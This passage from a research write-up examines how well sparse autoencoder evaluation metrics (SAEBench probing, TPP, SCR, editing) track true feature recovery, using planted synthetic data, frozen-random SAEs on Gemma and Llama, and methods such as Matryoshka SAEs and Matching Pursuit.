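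On the crowded data, TopK recovered almost all the planted features and BatchTopK almost none. This gap has no clear equivalent in language models. According to Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page, TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU and p-annealed SAEs are often difficult to tell apart on the benchmark suite's metrics. Either the metrics don't detect the difference or it doesn't exist in language models.

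### Probes on latents and probes on activations

The language-model evidence for the third finding comes mainly from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025). As Chanin summarises it, probes trained on SAE latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression when labels were scarce, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. One might expect an SAE to help in these conditions, because a probe that uses a few meaningful latents has less room to learn accidental patterns.

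Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present the gap they found between the best SAE and linear probes as a reproduction of this result, but the two comparisons aren't quite the same. Kantamneni and colleagues trained their SAE probes on labels, while the F1 scores on SynthSAEBench come from single latents, with no training on labels. The closer equivalent on planted data is Chanin's test of probes that use up to 16 latents. These probes were nearly perfect for almost every SAE, although the samples were balanced. This suggests that labels can make up for much of the SAEs' weakness on planted data, whereas a gap remains on language models.

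One possible reason is that labels in language tasks rarely correspond to one feature. The label "this text is about sport" may depend on hundreds of features, some of which the SAE has missed. The result with planted features shows only that single latents can be poor detectors even when the label matches a feature exactly.

Chanin also cites negative results on other tasks. A Google DeepMind team found that SAEs did worse than simple baselines on a probing task related to safety, and Wu and colleagues found that steering a model with SAE latents worked less well than prompting it. These results don't show whether the SAEs missed the true features, because an SAE could find them all and still do worse than a method designed for the task.

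### Checking the proxy metrics

If proxy metrics such as those in SAEBench tracked recovery of the true features, researchers could use them to check success on a language model. Chanin tested this by training 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, with five architectures at seven values of L0. He then built synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests and measured how well each test's ranking of the SAEs agreed with their rankings by MCC and F1:

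- Sparse probing trains a classifier on a few latents to detect a property.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of four related classes, such as professions. It deletes the latents that most damage one probe and measures how much more that probe suffers than the others.
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, for example data in which all the doctors are men. It then deletes the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

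The synthetic versions replace professions and genders with planted features. Sparse probing, for example, has 92 tasks. Some test whether a single feature is firing, and others test for a combination such as "A and B". The table shows rank correlations with MCC, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Test | Fewest latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
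| Sparse probing, combinations (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing does reasonably well. Its scores track MCC more closely than they track F1, probably because a probe's threshold can be fitted to exclude weak false positives. SCR seems acceptable with 10 latents, its standard setting, but even then it ranks a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, better SAEs tend to get worse scores.

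TPP fails at its standard setting of 10 latents. Its correlations with F1 are negative at every setting. It also fails a control that uses the 12,288 rarest features, which are outside the range a 4,096-latent SAE should learn. A good test's scores on these features should correlate only weakly with an SAE's quality, but TPP's correlations with MCC are higher on them, at 0.42 to 0.75.

Sparse probing mostly passes the same control on the standard data. But when features fire 1.5 times as often, its correlation on single rare features rises from 0.23 to 0.73. Chanin suggests that the probe can then detect the rare features indirectly, through other latents that tend to fire with them.

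Chanin also tested the metrics on Gemma 2 2B. He trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them repeatedly during training, because a good metric should generally improve as an SAE trains. The test is a rare chance to compare the same metrics on planted data and a language model.

The two checks broadly agree for SCR. With 50 or more latents, its scores on Gemma fell during training for all four SAEs. The checks disagree for TPP, which tracked MCC better on planted data when it deleted more latents, but improved during training on Gemma only when it deleted few. With 50 or more, it declined for every SAE. More training may not always improve an SAE's features, so the Gemma check isn't conclusive. But the disagreement shows that a metric's best setting on planted data may not carry over to language models.

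A version of sparse probing that used 113 datasets instead of five was the most reliable metric on Gemma. Repeating it on the same SAE changed the score so little that a difference of 0.008 between two SAEs would be meaningful. But it was still poor at distinguishing four variants of the Matryoshka SAE. Only seven of 34 metrics showed a clear difference between these variants, and four of the seven measured reconstruction.

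Using synthetic data to validate these metrics is also somewhat circular. If SynthSAEBench doesn't resemble Gemma closely enough, a metric that tracks the true features on the benchmark might not track them on Gemma.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

In the language-model half of their study, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an SAE must learn good directions to score well. They trained ordinary SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B, along with three restricted versions. One kept the decoder fixed at random directions, and another kept the encoder fixed. The third, called soft-frozen, let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

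Their headline figures compare the restricted SAEs with ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). No single restricted SAE achieved all of these scores. For BatchTopK with an L0 of 160, the averages over three seeds were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
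| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing figure of 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, which did badly at editing. The editing figure of 0.73 comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which was well behind on probing when the probe could use five latents. The frozen decoder's directions also carried some information about Gemma, because the team drew them at random from a distribution with the same covariance as Gemma's activations. This raised the decoder's explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57.

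The editing test transfers latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris. The score averages success at both aims, so an edit that does nothing would get about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE had an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, but it still scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The frozen decoder's 0.554 on Gemma is therefore close to the score for doing nothing, and the test barely distinguishes between the SAEs on Llama.

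The ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama. With only three seeds each, the remaining comparisons can't show that the SAEs were equally good.

The soft-frozen SAE is the hardest to interpret because it can still learn a lot. Each latent can turn by up to 37 degrees while keeping a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. A latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, and the closest of 73,728 random latents can go from about 0.10 to 0.68. A cosine of 0.68 is below the 0.8 threshold for recovery but far above chance. The encoder is also free to learn exactly when each feature is present.

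Korznikov and colleagues argue that ordinary SAEs may also stay close to their random starting directions. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, close to its final 0.86, while most of its decoder directions had barely moved. This shows that an SAE can reconstruct well with little movement, but the directions may have moved further in the remaining 95% of training, when the SAE might have learned more accurate features.

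A stricter limit gives stronger evidence for their view. When the team required a cosine of at least 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees, no latent could have a cosine much above 0.4 with a typical feature. Yet the score for probing with one latent fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, and the score for editing from 0.728 to 0.681. Good scores on these tests evidently don't require accurate decoder directions.

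Chanin tested an SAE on Gemma with a random encoder and decoder, adjusting only the threshold to give it the usual L0. The random SAE scored 0.69 for interpretability, compared with 0.79 for the trained SAE, 0.29 compared with 0.70 for editing, and 0.74 compared with 0.86 for probing with five latents. The tests can therefore detect that an SAE has learned nothing, though a score of 0.74 could easily be mistaken for modest success. They are much worse at detecting that an SAE has learned only part of what it should.

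The results from the frozen SAEs suggest that other popular tests share the weakness that the team's synthetic experiment exposed in explained variance. But they don't show that ordinary SAEs on Gemma failed to find its features, and Korznikov and colleagues describe the work as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. Training the same frozen SAEs on data with planted features would connect the two halves of the study, because MCC and F1 would show how much the SAEs had learned.

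### Methods that started on planted data

The Matryoshka SAE is the best example of a method whose success carried over to language models. It prevented most absorption on a planted tree. On language models, Neuronpedia reports that larger dictionaries had worse absorption and SCR scores in the other architectures tested, while the scores of Matryoshka SAEs generally held steady or improved. SCR is a doubtful measure, but the absorption result is what one would expect from the planted experiment.

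Matching Pursuit was the only method to preserve the structure of planted trees with similar siblings. On language models, it has reconstructed activations well but scored poorly on SAEBench. The planted trees may have been unrealistic, or the benchmark may not measure the structure that Matching Pursuit preserves.

In a newer case, Claude improved an SAE on SynthSAEBench. *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* warns readers not to adopt all of the changes yet, because the team had not verified them on language models. In a comment on the post, the author proposes testing the design on synthetic models with different correlations and feature frequencies. Another suggestion is to have a second Claude search for settings that make the method fail. Either test would show whether the method works only on the data used to develop it, though neither could replace a test on a language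 model.

Bussmann, a reader who helped design the Matryoshka SAE and had also used a group of Claude agents, reported an even higher F1 on the same task. The method switches off unhelpful latents only after training, so researchers could try it on existing language-model SAEs without retraining them.
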